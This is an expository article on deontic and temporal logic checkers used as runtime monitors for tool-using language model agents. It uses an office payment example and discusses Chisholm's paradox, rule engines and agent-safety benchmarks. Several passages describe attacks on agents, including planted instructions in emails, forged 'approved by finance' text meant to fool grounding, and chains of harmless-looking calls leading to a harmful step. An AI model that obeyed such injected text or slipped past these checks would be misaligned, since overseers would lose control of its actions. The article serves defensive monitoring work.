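# Deontic logic checkers as runtime monitors for language model agents

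## What a norm checker does and why people propose one

A norm checker is a program that compares each action a language model agent proposes with formal rules, then blocks the action or lets it run. The agent is a language model that calls tools to take actions such as sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. The rules are called norms, and each one forbids, permits or requires an action, possibly under certain conditions. The checker is ordinary software outside the model.

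Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Although the subject is named after it, few of the systems researchers have tested on agents use deontic logic in the strict sense. Most use temporal logic, which deals with the order and timing of events, or a plain list of rules about single actions.

### The agent's loop

A user gives the agent a task. The model reads it and writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is done or the agent gives up. The ordered record of messages, calls and results is the trace of the run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the checking program reads only the trace and does not observe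 or constrain the model's internal reasoning.

The checker runs after the agent proposes a call and before the call executes, so a block can still prevent harm. The call also has a fixed form by then. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs after the agent's framework has validated the call against its schema and that works on typed fields instead of free text.

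A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports violations. If it also blocks or changes the next action, it is a shield.

Kekatos and colleagues observe that a transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because no one approved it. A checker that looked only at the pending call would miss these dangers, because neither fact appears in the call. Many useful norms therefore concern the history of the run, so the checker has to keep some record of it.

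### The four parts

Every norm checker needs formal norms, written in a language that a machine can evaluate. It also needs a grounding step, which determines which predicates (yes-or-no properties such as "this payee is known") are true of the actual situation. A decision engine then derives a verdict from the norms and the predicate values. Finally, the checker responds by allowing the call, blocking it, allowing it with advice to the agent, or only recording what happened.

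Joshi and colleagues divide the process into extracting, evaluating and applying, which correspond to grounding, engine and response. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, divides the field into specification, verification and enforcement. Grounding has no separate stage in that scheme but deserves one, because a correct rule and a correct engine will still give the wrong verdict if the description of the situation is false.

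### A running example

Suppose a firm gives an office agent four tools for reading an inbox, looking up past transactions, sending money and notifying the finance department. The firm sets three rules.

- R1: The agent must not transfer money to a new payee unless the user has confirmed the payee and the amount.
- R2: If such a transfer goes out unconfirmed, the agent must notify finance within 24 hours. It must not notify finance of confirmed transfers.
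- R3: Transfers that the finance officer has ordered are exempt from R1.

On Monday the user writes, "Pay last week's invoices." The agent reads the inbox, finds an invoice for 1,840 euros from a printing company called Harlow, looks up past transactions, and proposes to send that amount to the account on the invoice.

The norm that bears on this call is R1 with its exemption. With *p* for the payee and *a* for the amount, one can write it as

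transfer(*p*, *a*) ∧ new(*p*) ∧ ¬confirmed(*p*, *a*) ∧ ¬ordered(*p*, *a*) → forbidden

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula folds R3 into R1 as one more condition, which is the crudest way to handle an exemption but will do for now.

Grounding has to determine whether each of four predicates is true. The tool's name shows that the call is a transfer, and the transaction records show that the firm has never paid this account, so the payee is new. It is harder to determine whether the user confirmed the transfer. The user asked for the invoices to be paid but named neither Harlow nor the sum, so the predicate is false on a strict reading, though a lenient reader might say that the instruction covered every invoice in the inbox. The last predicate is whether there is an order from the finance officer. Suppose the email ends with "approved by finance". Anyone can type that, so a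 careful grounding step looks for an order from the officer's own account, finds none, and returns false.

The engine then mechanically substitutes the values true, true, false and false, and derives that R1 forbids the transfer. The checker blocks the call and returns a message that names the rule and the missing confirmation. The agent can then ask the user, who confirms the transfer of 1,840 euros to Harlow. When the agent proposes the same call again, the confirmation predicate is now true and the transfer goes through.

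If the firm had set its checker only to record, the first transfer would have gone through and R2 would have applied. R2 is awkward for a program that waits for calls, because an agent breaks it by doing nothing for 24 hours. There is no proposed action to block, so the checker must track how much time has passed.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal is older than language model agents. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wanted robots to perform only actions that a machine could prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by their overseers. The overseers would pick an ethical code, experts would formalise it, and a theorem prover would check whether actions were permissible under it. If the prover reached no verdict, the robot would suspend its action and wait for humans to decide.

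Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to free organs for five other people. The other could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. They wrote down four candidate codes and checked whether each one entailed the best outcome, in which neither robot does either thing. Only the code that imposed the right duty on both robots did. The proof assumes, however, that the robots carry out whatever the code stringently obliges them to do. We can't assume that of a language model, which is why present-day checkers stand between the model and its tools instead of relying on the model to follow a proof.

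Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their method. It did not specify what a robot should do after someone had already violated a duty, which is the situation R2 covers. They expected expressive logics to be slow. They also held that the method cannot work where people cannot state the governing principles in clear language.

One of their premises no longer holds. In 2006 a machine could not work from rules in ordinary English, so the rules had to be formalised. A language model can read the firm's three rules as written and will often follow them, so the reason to formalise them today is to gain assurance that the model complies.

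Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which his laboratory at Georgia Tech built as a prototype a few years later, is closer in layout to a modern checker. It was designed for armed robots and sat between the controller that proposed an action and the actuators that would carry it out. One module turned sensor and mission data into logical assertions, and another tested them against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor allowed a lethal action only if the action broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the strike and reported which constraint it would have violated.

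Although discussions of the prototype refer to deontic logic, it encoded its constraints in ordinary propositional logic. It also assumed the robot could tell combatants from civilians with a known degree of certainty. This is the grounding problem again, and the governor did not solve it.

### The case for checking outside the model

The usual alternative to a checker is to write the rules into the model's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Joshi and colleagues object that a model's reasoning varies from run to run. They note that even the designers of A2AS, an industry security framework that places policies in the model's context, concede that the model may misread a policy or comply with it only in part. An external engine returns the same verdict every time it is given the same rules and facts. Joshi and colleagues also report that the American agencies CISA and NSA and their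 counterparts in allied countries recommend checking policy at each tool call, whereas some systems check only at startup.

Bringsjord and colleagues had put the case in terms of trust. Software that has passed many tests can still fail on the next case, whereas a proof covers all cases. The argument is sound, but in a norm checker it applies only to the engine. One can prove that the engine never passes a call that R1 forbids, given the predicate values, but this doesn't show that "confirmed" was true on Monday morning.

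Keeping the checker separate from the model also means that an email with hidden instructions may change what the agent does but does not change R1. Whether the email can affect the checker's decisions depends on how the checker does its grounding, which varies between systems. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which presents a policy system called FORGE, notes that an earlier tool, ShieldAgent, evaluates some of its predicates with a language model, and that another, GuardAgent, uses a separate model to judge actions. Such designs lose some of the determinism that makes a checker attractive, but they can judge things that no database records.

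Accountability is another reason to propose a checker. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial firms in which an agent starts as a cautious pilot and staff gradually relax its confirmation requirements, until it acts with authority that nobody decided to grant. When someone later challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorised it. A checker can record which rule matched each call and which version of the rulebook was in force. The prototype built by Joshi and colleagues does this, although its log is not tamper-evident and does not hold enough information to reproduce every decision in full.

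These arguments are based on how a checker is designed, so they don't show that its verdicts are correct. A checker can return consistent, well-documented verdicts and still be wrong about which actions are harmful. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### From tool calls to existential safety

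*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 post by davidad, makes a far bolder claim for formal constraints. Davidad is the pen name of David Dalrymple, who later directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. His Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns finite trajectories, or possible courses of events, in a formal model of the world. It holds that these trajectories have a set of human-understandable features such that, if all the features stay near zero, we can be reasonably confident that humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe. It also holds that keeping these features near zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within scientific reach.

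The features measure violations, so zero is the best possible score. Proponents hope these features can be far simpler than the whole of human values. Davidad has compared the task to protecting someone's hearing. A person can know that sound below 80 decibels will do no damage without understanding music. His leading candidate for the features was the violation of boundaries, such as the one between a person and their surroundings. He was also encouraged by the history of law, where increasingly formal bright-line rules against bad acts seem to have helped reduce such acts.

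Davidad's constraints would cover everything that might follow from an AI system's policy, rather than individual tool calls. A verifier would have to bound the risk in advance, relative to a world model that people would first have to build. To apply R1, a checker needs only one proposed transfer and the record of a single run. Even if a checker stopped every bad transfer in an office, that would not be evidence that such a world model is feasible, and office checkers would be just as useful if the hypothesis failed.

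Critics reply that no finite list of duties could ensure existential safety. For example, a rule against crossing people's boundaries would forbid surgery even when a surgeon is right to operate. The same rule would allow an AI system to run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to, and then stop maintaining it, which might kill everyone.

A defender can answer that the surgeon's patient has consented, and that the AI system has broken a promise to support people who relied on it. The surgeon case does little to weaken the hypothesis, which requires only safety from catastrophe and can tolerate a rule that forbids some good acts. The abandoned economy is a more serious problem because it is a catastrophe that the rule permits. The defender must add a duty about promises or dependence to exclude it, and then look for the next gap. A complete list of duties may still be possible,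 but the post asserts that a sufficient set exists without supplying one. Until somebody does, the burden of proof seems to lie with the defender.

Davidad has since changed his plans. In March 2024 he marked the post as largely outdated by his programme's thesis. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and broaden its toolkit for mathematical assurance because frontier models had improved faster than he expected. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann judged timely international agreement on deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before. Davidad has also come to think alignment is much easier than he once thought, as he explains in *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether good is a natural abstraction. These changes don't refute the hypothesis,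 but less now depends on whether it is true.

### Four benchmarks and two rates

For checkers of tool calls, by contrast, there is something to measure. Four benchmarks supply most of the material.

- AgentDojo tests agents on banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the content that the agent reads.
- STAC consists of 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless one by one and lead up to a harmful last step.
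- R-Judge is a collection of agent records with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour, some of them from smart homes, traffic and phones.
- Tau-bench tests agents on transactions that they carry out with tools.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge through a temporal-logic monitor, without running any agent. In one of their STAC examples, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation of a deletion and then deletes. Their grounding step discards the search and the reading, and turns the rest into two events for the monitor, an approval followed by a destructive action. The rule requires an earlier approval for every risky action, so the monitor reports no violation. In another chain, the agent exports data with no approval anywhere in the record, and the monitor reports a violation.

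The detection rate is the share of harmful runs on which a checker raises a violation, and the benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it does. Neither means much alone, since a checker that fired on every run would score 100% on both. STAC contains only attacks, so it can provide a detection rate but not a benign firing rate.

The detection rate also depends on which runs count as harmful. Kekatos and colleagues most closely studied the AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, in which an attacker tried to mislead the agent in 6,680 runs and succeeded in 1,931. They compute the detection rate over the successful attacks. They have only 123 harmless runs, so the benign firing rate has a wide margin of error.

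A benign firing marks a run in which a shield would have intervened, but the task would not necessarily have failed. Replaying old recordings cannot show what the agent would have done next. It might have asked the user for confirmation and finished the task, or it might have given up.

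## What deontic logic adds to a list of prohibitions

A plain list of prohibitions can express R1, because a checker only has to match a call against a description of forbidden transfers. R2 and R3 need more than a list, because R2 creates a duty that applies only when the agent has broken another rule, and R3 permits something that R1 would otherwise forbid. Logicians have worked on both patterns for decades. Their best-known system fails on R2, and most of what deontic logic can offer a checker comes from attempts to repair that system.

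### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic puts operators in front of sentences. O *a* means that *a* is obligatory, P *a* that it is permitted, and F *a* that it is forbidden. O is enough to define the other two:

P *a* = ¬O¬*a*

F *a* = O¬*a*

An action is forbidden if there is a duty to refrain from it, and permitted otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the comparison between duty and necessity back to at least the tenth century, but the subject became a full branch of symbolic logic only with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951.

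The benchmark system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic.

- K: O(*a* → *b*) → (O *a* → O *b*). If it is obligatory that *a* brings *b* with it, and *a* is obligatory, then *b* is obligatory too.
- D: O *a* → P *a*. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so an action and its opposite are never both obligatory.

SDL also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. The rule sounds odd but does little harm, and it keeps SDL within a well-studied family of modal logics, where it is called KD.

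Logicians usually interpret the operators using ideal worlds, meaning possible courses of events in which everyone does everything they ought to do. O *a* is true if *a* holds in all the ideal worlds, P *a* if it holds in at least one, and F *a* if it holds in none. Axiom D then means that there is at least one ideal world.

SDL has no axiom that derives *a* from O *a*, because people and agents break rules. It can therefore describe a violation, O *a* ∧ ¬*a*, without contradiction. Axiom D also lets a firm test its rulebook before the agent starts work. Suppose someone adds a rule that the agent must pay every invoice on the day it arrives. If an invoice comes from a new supplier while the user is on holiday, the new rule requires the transfer and R1 forbids it. An engine that uses axiom D can find this clash, but a list of prohibitions cannot express the duty to pay.

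The definition of permission is less helpful, because it makes everything permitted that no rule forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real bodies of rules have gaps, where the authorities have neither allowed nor prohibited something. If the firm gave its agent a tool for deleting files, SDL would count deletion as permitted, although nobody had considered it. R3 is what logicians call a strong permission. Someone issued it, and it sets aside a prohibition that would otherwise apply. SDL can't distinguish this kind of permission from that of an action that no rule mentions.

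Alan R. Anderson showed that all three operators can be defined with a single extra symbol. Let *s* mean that someone has violated a norm, and let O *a* mean that, necessarily, if *a* fails then *s* is true. If we also assume that a violation is not inevitable, every theorem of SDL follows. The label "forbidden" in a plain rule list serves much the same purpose as *s*, so SDL adds less to such a list than one might expect from its operators.

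### Chisholm's paradox in the office

Suppose the firm has set its checker only to record, and on Monday the agent pays Harlow without asking the user. Let *c* mean that the agent obtained confirmation for this payment, and *n* that it notifies finance. We can write the relevant parts of R1 and R2, together with what happened, in SDL as follows.

1. O *c*
2. O(*c* → ¬*n*)
3. ¬*c* → O *n*
4. ¬*c*

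A clerk would have no trouble with these instructions. The agent should have asked, and then it would have had nothing to report. Because it didn't ask, it must now tell finance. This duty, in line 3, is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that arises when someone breaks another duty. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of the same form as these instructions in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if and only if he goes.

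SDL turns the four lines into a contradiction:

- By axiom K, line 2 gives O *c* → O¬*n*. With line 1, this gives O¬*n*, so the agent must not notify finance.
- Lines 3 and 4 give O *n*, so the agent must notify finance.
- By axiom D, O *n* gives ¬O¬*n*, which contradicts the first result.

In classical logic, a contradiction proves any sentence *q*, such as "the agent may send 50,000 euros to a stranger" or "the agent must not read its inbox". Since O¬*n* is provable, so is "O¬*n* or *q*", and since ¬O¬*n* is also provable, *q* follows. A checker that allows a call whenever it can prove the call permitted would therefore allow every call, and one that blocks a call whenever it can prove the call forbidden would block every call. Either checker would have worked well until the first violation, but its verdicts would be worthless afterwards.

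The problem arises because SDL defines obligations using only ideal worlds, and in all of them the agent gets confirmation and sends no notice. Once the agent has paid without asking, the firm needs to know which of the remaining options is best, but SDL doesn't rank options that are less than ideal.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* examines several quick ways to avoid the paradox, using a broken promise and an apology in place of a payment and a notice. One is to give up axiom D. The four lines would then be consistent, but they would still imply both O *n* and O¬*n*, which together give O(*n* ∧ ¬*n*). A contradiction implies every sentence, so by axiom K every action would be both obligatory and forbidden.

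Rewriting the lines doesn't help either. If line 2 becomes *c* → O¬*n*, it follows from line 4 alone, because propositional logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. The firm's ban on needless notices would then add nothing to the fact that the agent didn't ask. If line 3 becomes O(¬*c* → *n*), it follows from line 1 alone. Lines 3 and 4 would then no longer imply O *n*, so the checker would have no basis for starting the 24-hour clock.

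Even where a repair removes the contradiction, the result is often odd. If O *c* and O *n* both stand, SDL and its close relatives derive O(*c* ∧ *n*), which means that the agent ought to obtain confirmation and also report that it did not.

A checker that attaches times to duties would avoid the clash in R2, because the agent should get confirmation before the payment and notify finance afterwards. This doesn't work in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* shows with an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. In their example, there ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be signs. When there are dogs, attaching times doesn't help, because everything in the case is simultaneous. An office could easily have similar rules. A shared folder ought to contain no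 customer data, and it ought to carry a privacy notice only if it does contain some.

### Three repairs

The most common repair makes obligation conditional from the start. O(*b* | *a*) means that *b* is obligatory given *a*. Logicians call this operator dyadic because it takes two sentences. Bengt Hansson proposed a semantics for it in 1969 that ranks possible worlds from best to worst. O(*b* | *a*) is true if *b* holds in all the best worlds among those where *a* holds.

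For the Harlow payment, we can rank the worlds with confirmation and no notice first, those with notice but no confirmation second, and the rest below. O *c* is true because the best worlds overall include confirmation. Among the worlds with confirmation, the best have no notice, so O(¬*n* | *c*) is true. Among those without confirmation, the best have a notice, so O(*n* | ¬*c*) is also true. All three obligations are consistent with the agent's failure to ask, so the contradiction is gone.

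Hansson's semantics doesn't allow factual detachment, the step from ¬*c* (there was no confirmation) and O(*n* | ¬*c*) (a notice is obligatory if there was no confirmation) to O *n* (a notice is obligatory). The step fails because the best worlds overall are still those with confirmation and no notice. The checker would therefore have a rule about notices but couldn't use it to conclude that the agent must now send one.

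Some logicians therefore accept factual detachment without restriction, and they face a problem that James Forrester raised in 1984. Suppose that a man ought to kill his mother gently if he is going to kill her, and that he is in fact going to kill her. Factual detachment then implies that he has a duty to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that there are two quite different kinds of conditional obligation and that each captures only part of what "ought" means. The question is still open, and Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, offers another solution, which explains "ought" by drawing on a theory of how people update default assumptions.

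A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits a norm checker well, because the trace shows what is settled. If the agent has only proposed the payment, it can still avoid breaking R1, so the checker should apply R1 and ignore R2. If the unconfirmed payment has gone through, the duty to notify finance takes effect. The checker must then record the missing confirmation as a violation instead of treating it as something the agent still has to obtain. Otherwise O *c* and O(¬*n* | *c*) could bring back the duty not to notify.

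José Carmo and Andrew Jones draw a similar distinction with two operators, one for what is ideally obligatory and one for what is actually obligatory. In their system, the agent ideally ought to have confirmation and send no notice, but actually ought to send the notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can act on both duties and that it is unclear which should guide action. The objection has less force for a checker, which can record violations of the ideal duties and instruct the agent by the actual ones.

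R3 calls for a different repair. In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If R1 proves a transfer forbidden and R3 proves it permitted, the result is another contradiction. Defeasible rules avoid this because their conclusions hold only until a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. One can keep R1 and R3 as separate rules and add a priority:

- r1: an unconfirmed transfer to a new payee ⇒ forbidden
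- r3: a transfer that the finance officer ordered ⇒ permitted
- r3 overrides r1

The engine finds the rules whose conditions are true and, where their conclusions conflict, follows the stronger rule. If the firm later decides that orders from a locked account don't count, it can add a rule r4 that overrides r3, without changing r1. A checker called the normative supervisor uses rules of this kind.

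Giving one rule priority over another works for exceptions, but not for rules about what the agent must do after a violation. A transfer that the finance officer ordered breaks no rule. If the agent makes a transfer without asking, it breaks R1 even if it reports the transfer afterwards, as R2 requires. Encoding R2 as an exception to R1 would let the agent pay anyone without asking, as long as it wrote to finance afterwards.

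Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, replace the deontic operators with constraints. They use answer set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules of a program. A duty becomes a constraint that excludes some of these sets, and it never produces new facts itself. The language has two kinds of negation. `-p` means that *p* is false, and `not p` means that the program cannot derive *p*. A line that begins with `:-` lists a combination that must not occur. Their program for Chisholm's puzzle, adapted to the office, looks like this:

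```
-confirm :- not confirm, not -confirm.
:- confirm, not -notify.
:- -confirm, not notify.
-confirm.
```

The first line is the duty to obtain confirmation. If the program can derive neither `confirm` nor `-confirm`, this line derives `-confirm` from the absence of `-confirm`, which is impossible, so the solver rejects that set of facts. The last line independently establishes that there was no confirmation, which pre-empts the duty. If the solver is free to choose whether the agent notifies finance, it accepts only one set of facts, in which there is no confirmation and the agent notifies finance. The agent therefore gets the right instruction without a contradiction. The approach also handles the example of the dogs and the warning signs.

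However, the violation switches off the duty. If a shield added an unconfirmed payment to this program as a fact and checked whether an acceptable set remained, it would find one and let the payment through. Gupta and colleagues argue that people resolve these puzzles easily and that a formal solution should be simple too, but this program is simple partly because it keeps no record that anyone broke a duty. They also give a longer version in which a separate fact, `ignore_obligation`, becomes true when the solver drops the duty. A shield could block the payment when that fact is true, and a monitor could log it. They handle exceptions in the same way as violations, so programmers would still have to name the two differently to tell an exempt payment from a wrongful one.

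### Is temporal logic enough?

Most agent checkers use temporal logic in place of deontic operators. This is often linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a sequence of states. G *a* means that *a* holds now and at every later moment. F *a* means that *a* holds now or at some later moment, so in temporal formulas F stands for "eventually", not "forbidden". A monitor can evaluate many such formulas while the trace is still growing.

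Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that LTL can represent norms properly. A system either satisfies an ordinary constraint or fails it. A norm, however, can be violated without any inconsistency, and sometimes the offender can make up for the violation, which leaves the outcome legal but less than ideal. He argues this using a fictional Privacy Act with three sections, whose structure resembles that of real Australian privacy law.

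- Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
- If someone collects personal information illegally, destroying it before accessing it is a defence.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Let *A* stand for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it unread, *C* for a court order and *D* for collecting medical information. The Act treats personal and medical information as separate categories and gives five outcomes.

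| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *C* | compliant |
| no *C*, but *A* and then *B* | weakly compliant, since *B* compensates for the violation |
| no *C*, but *A* without *B* | violation of the ban on personal data |
| no *C*, but *D* | violation of the ban on medical data |
| no *C*, no *A*, no *D* | compliant |

The duty to destroy the data is what Governatori calls a compensatory obligation. Unlike the usual contrary-to-duty obligation, it applies only when collecting the data was a violation. If collection alone triggered the duty, an investigator with a court order would have to destroy the evidence. Likewise, a transfer ordered by the finance officer doesn't violate R1 even if the user hasn't confirmed it, so it shouldn't cause the agent to report the officer's own order to the finance department. R2 as written doesn't specify whether a notice makes up for an unconfirmed transfer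 or only limits the damage, so the firm must decide.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the offence of collecting it, but doesn't mean the company was ever permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

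His LTL version of the Act has four formulas:

- N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*)
- N2: *C* → F *A*
- N3: G¬*A* → G¬*D*
- N4: F *A* → F *D*

The symbol ⊗ is his own addition. The formula ¬*A* ⊗ *B* means that either *A* never happens, or *A* happens and *B* happens at the same time or later. The use of F for permission follows from the standard definitions. A prohibition on *A* has to hold at every moment, so he writes it as G¬*A*. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so permission for *A* is ¬G¬*A*, which in LTL is equivalent to F *A*.

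In the company's case, *A* and *D* happen at one moment, *B* happens at the next, and *C* never holds. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because its condition, that *A* never happens, is false. N4 is true because both *A* and *D* happen. The run satisfies all four formulas, so it counts as compliant even though the medical collection was illegal.

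*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) replies that the translation is at fault. N2 was meant to say that a court order permits the collection of personal data, but it means that, given a court order, someone will eventually collect the data. N4 makes the same mistake about medical data. N3 was meant to extend a ban on *A* to *D*, but it places no limit on *D* once *A* has happened. The paper then sorts runs with three formulas of ordinary LTL.

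Fully compliant: G(*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*))

Weakly compliant: F(¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G(¬*C* ∧ *A* → F *B*) ∧ G(¬*C* → ¬*D*)

Violating: F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F *B*)))

A run is fully compliant if nobody ever collects personal or medical data without a court order. It is weakly compliant if someone collects personal data without an order at least once, the data is later destroyed every time, and nobody collects medical data without an order. It is a violation if someone collects medical data without an order, or collects personal data without an order and that data is never destroyed. Every possible run fits exactly one of these three categories. The company collected medical data (*D*) without a court order (*C*), so its run is a violation, as the lawyers said.

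The same method covers most of the office rules. Let *u* mean that an unconfirmed transfer to a new payee goes out, *w* that the finance officer ordered it, and *n* that the agent notifies finance. A run is fully compliant if G(*u* → *w*) holds and a violation if F(*u* ∧ ¬*w* ∧ ¬F *n*) holds. These formulas are too loose for practical use. F *n* has no time limit, so the agent could always notify finance later. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a deadline. A single notice would also make up for any number of earlier transfers, so each notice would have to refer to a particular payment.

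The reply succeeds on the question of what LTL can express. Governatori had already granted that his example defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself. He had also observed that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic (SDL), so the Privacy Act example gives no reason to prefer SDL. He suspects that the paradox comes from treating something as permitted whenever it happens in at least one legal state. A state with a compensated violation is still legal in a sense, so the violation itself would count as permitted.

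His remaining objection is that someone who writes formulas to fit the acceptable runs has already done the legal reasoning, which would make the check uninformative. The check is still informative, because a program can now apply the formulas to thousands of runs that nobody has classified. However, Alechina and colleagues did reason about the Act outside the logic, before they wrote their formulas. The Act allows anyone who is permitted to collect personal data to collect medical data. The formulas contain no permission, only *C*, because the group had worked out that only a court order gives this permission.

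Many logicians combine deontic operators, which express who owes what, with temporal operators, which express when. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes one such logic, in which an obligation has a condition, a required action and a deadline, and persists until someone discharges it. R2 fits this form, with the unconfirmed transfer as the condition, the notice as the action and 24 hours as the deadline.

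### When a norm changes

Suppose parliament amends the Privacy Act so that a person's consent, *E*, also permits the collection of their personal information. Only the first section needs new wording. The third refers to whatever the first permits, so consent now also allows the collection of medical data. In the three temporal formulas, by contrast, someone has to replace all six occurrences of *C* with *C* ∨ *E*. If they changed only the parts about personal data, a monitor would report lawful collections of medical data as violations.

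A defender of temporal logic can define "permitted" as an abbreviation for *C* ∨ *E* and use it throughout, so that the next amendment requires a single edit. This works well for the Privacy Act, and for a firm with three rules and one exemption. It works less well as exceptions multiply and have their own exceptions.

*Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) describes this problem in American rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as another rule specifies, and that other rule exempts donations of source plasma. One can merge the two into a duty to test every donation that isn't source plasma. But a third rule prescribes the kind of test kit for any test the first rule requires, so it needs a merged version too. The full text of the first rule has six exceptions, and other statements qualify those in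 turn. Since one statement can be an exception to several others, the merged rules can be exponentially larger than the originals.

Governatori describes a simple procedure for this merging. When one rule overrides another, the procedure adds the negation of the overriding rule's condition to the rule it overrides. The formula for R1 in the Harlow example has this form, with ¬ordered as the extra condition. A program could repeat the step after every change to the rulebook, but it would need a record of which rules are permissions and which rules override which. A defeasible rulebook contains this information, but a finished temporal formula leaves it out. A firm could therefore keep its norms as defeasible rules and generate the temporal formulas from them, provided the result doesn't grow too large to run.

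Dinesh and colleagues avoid the merging. They extend LTL with labels for obligations and permissions, and let one rule refer to another by name. No run can violate a permission, so permissions matter only as exceptions to obligations. When a donation is source plasma, their procedure marks that point in the run with a note that the exemption applies. It then checks for such a note before applying the rule that requires testing.

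The notes record what the rules require or allow, whether or not anyone complies. If a blood bank never tests an ordinary donation, the run fails, but the note that a test was due remains, and other rules can still depend on it. Governatori's N3 replaced "*A* is forbidden" with "*A* never happens", and so lost the distinction between a rule and compliance with it.

Keeping the references between rules takes computing time, because each time one rule refers to another, the procedure has to check whether one temporal formula follows from others. This problem is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, so no known method is fast on every input, and it is harder still if the rules use the operator "until". Drawing on their study of the blood-bank rules, Dinesh and colleagues found a condition under which much faster tests can replace these checks.

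## Engines that reason about permissions, duties and waivers

To enforce its rules on an agent, a firm can start with existing software. Companies have long used policy engines to decide who may open a file or restart a server, and several groups have built similar engines for tool calls. Most of these engines can only permit or deny an action. An engine based on deontic logic can also impose duties, waive them, and let one rule override another.

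### Permit-or-deny engines

Rego is the rule language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an engine that controls access to cloud software. Cedar is a similar language from Amazon. In Cedar, R1 could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when   { context.newPayee && !context.confirmed }
unless { context.orderedByFinance };
```

In Rego it could look like this, with an implied "and" between the lines:

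```
deny if {
    input.tool == "transfer"
    input.new_payee
    not input.confirmed
    not input.ordered_by_finance
}
```

Cedar and OPA both leave grounding to their users, who need another program to supply values such as `newPayee`. According to Joshi and colleagues, a forbid rule in Cedar always overrides a permit rule, so the firm can't add R3 as a separate permission and has to write it into R1, as the `unless` line does. OPA settles conflicts by the order in which it loads sets of rules. Joshi and colleagues add that neither language has a construct for duties, so R2 has no direct translation.

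AgentSpec is a rule language made for agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, illustrate it with a bank transfer much like the one to Harlow. Each rule names a triggering event, some conditions and a response:

```
rule @new_payee
trigger Transfer
check
    is_new_payee
    !is_confirmed
    !is_ordered_by_finance
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A developer or a language model writes the conditions as Python functions. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan, or run some other action.

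Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. In one, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the other 89 were in two categories where the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged about 91%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, including all 24 that broke the rule against unsafely unpacking stored data.

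In a test with household robots, the agent without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law. However, Wang and colleagues wrote their rules for the kinds of risk in the test sets. The results show that the language can express suitable rules, but they are weaker evidence of how well it handles risks that nobody foresaw.

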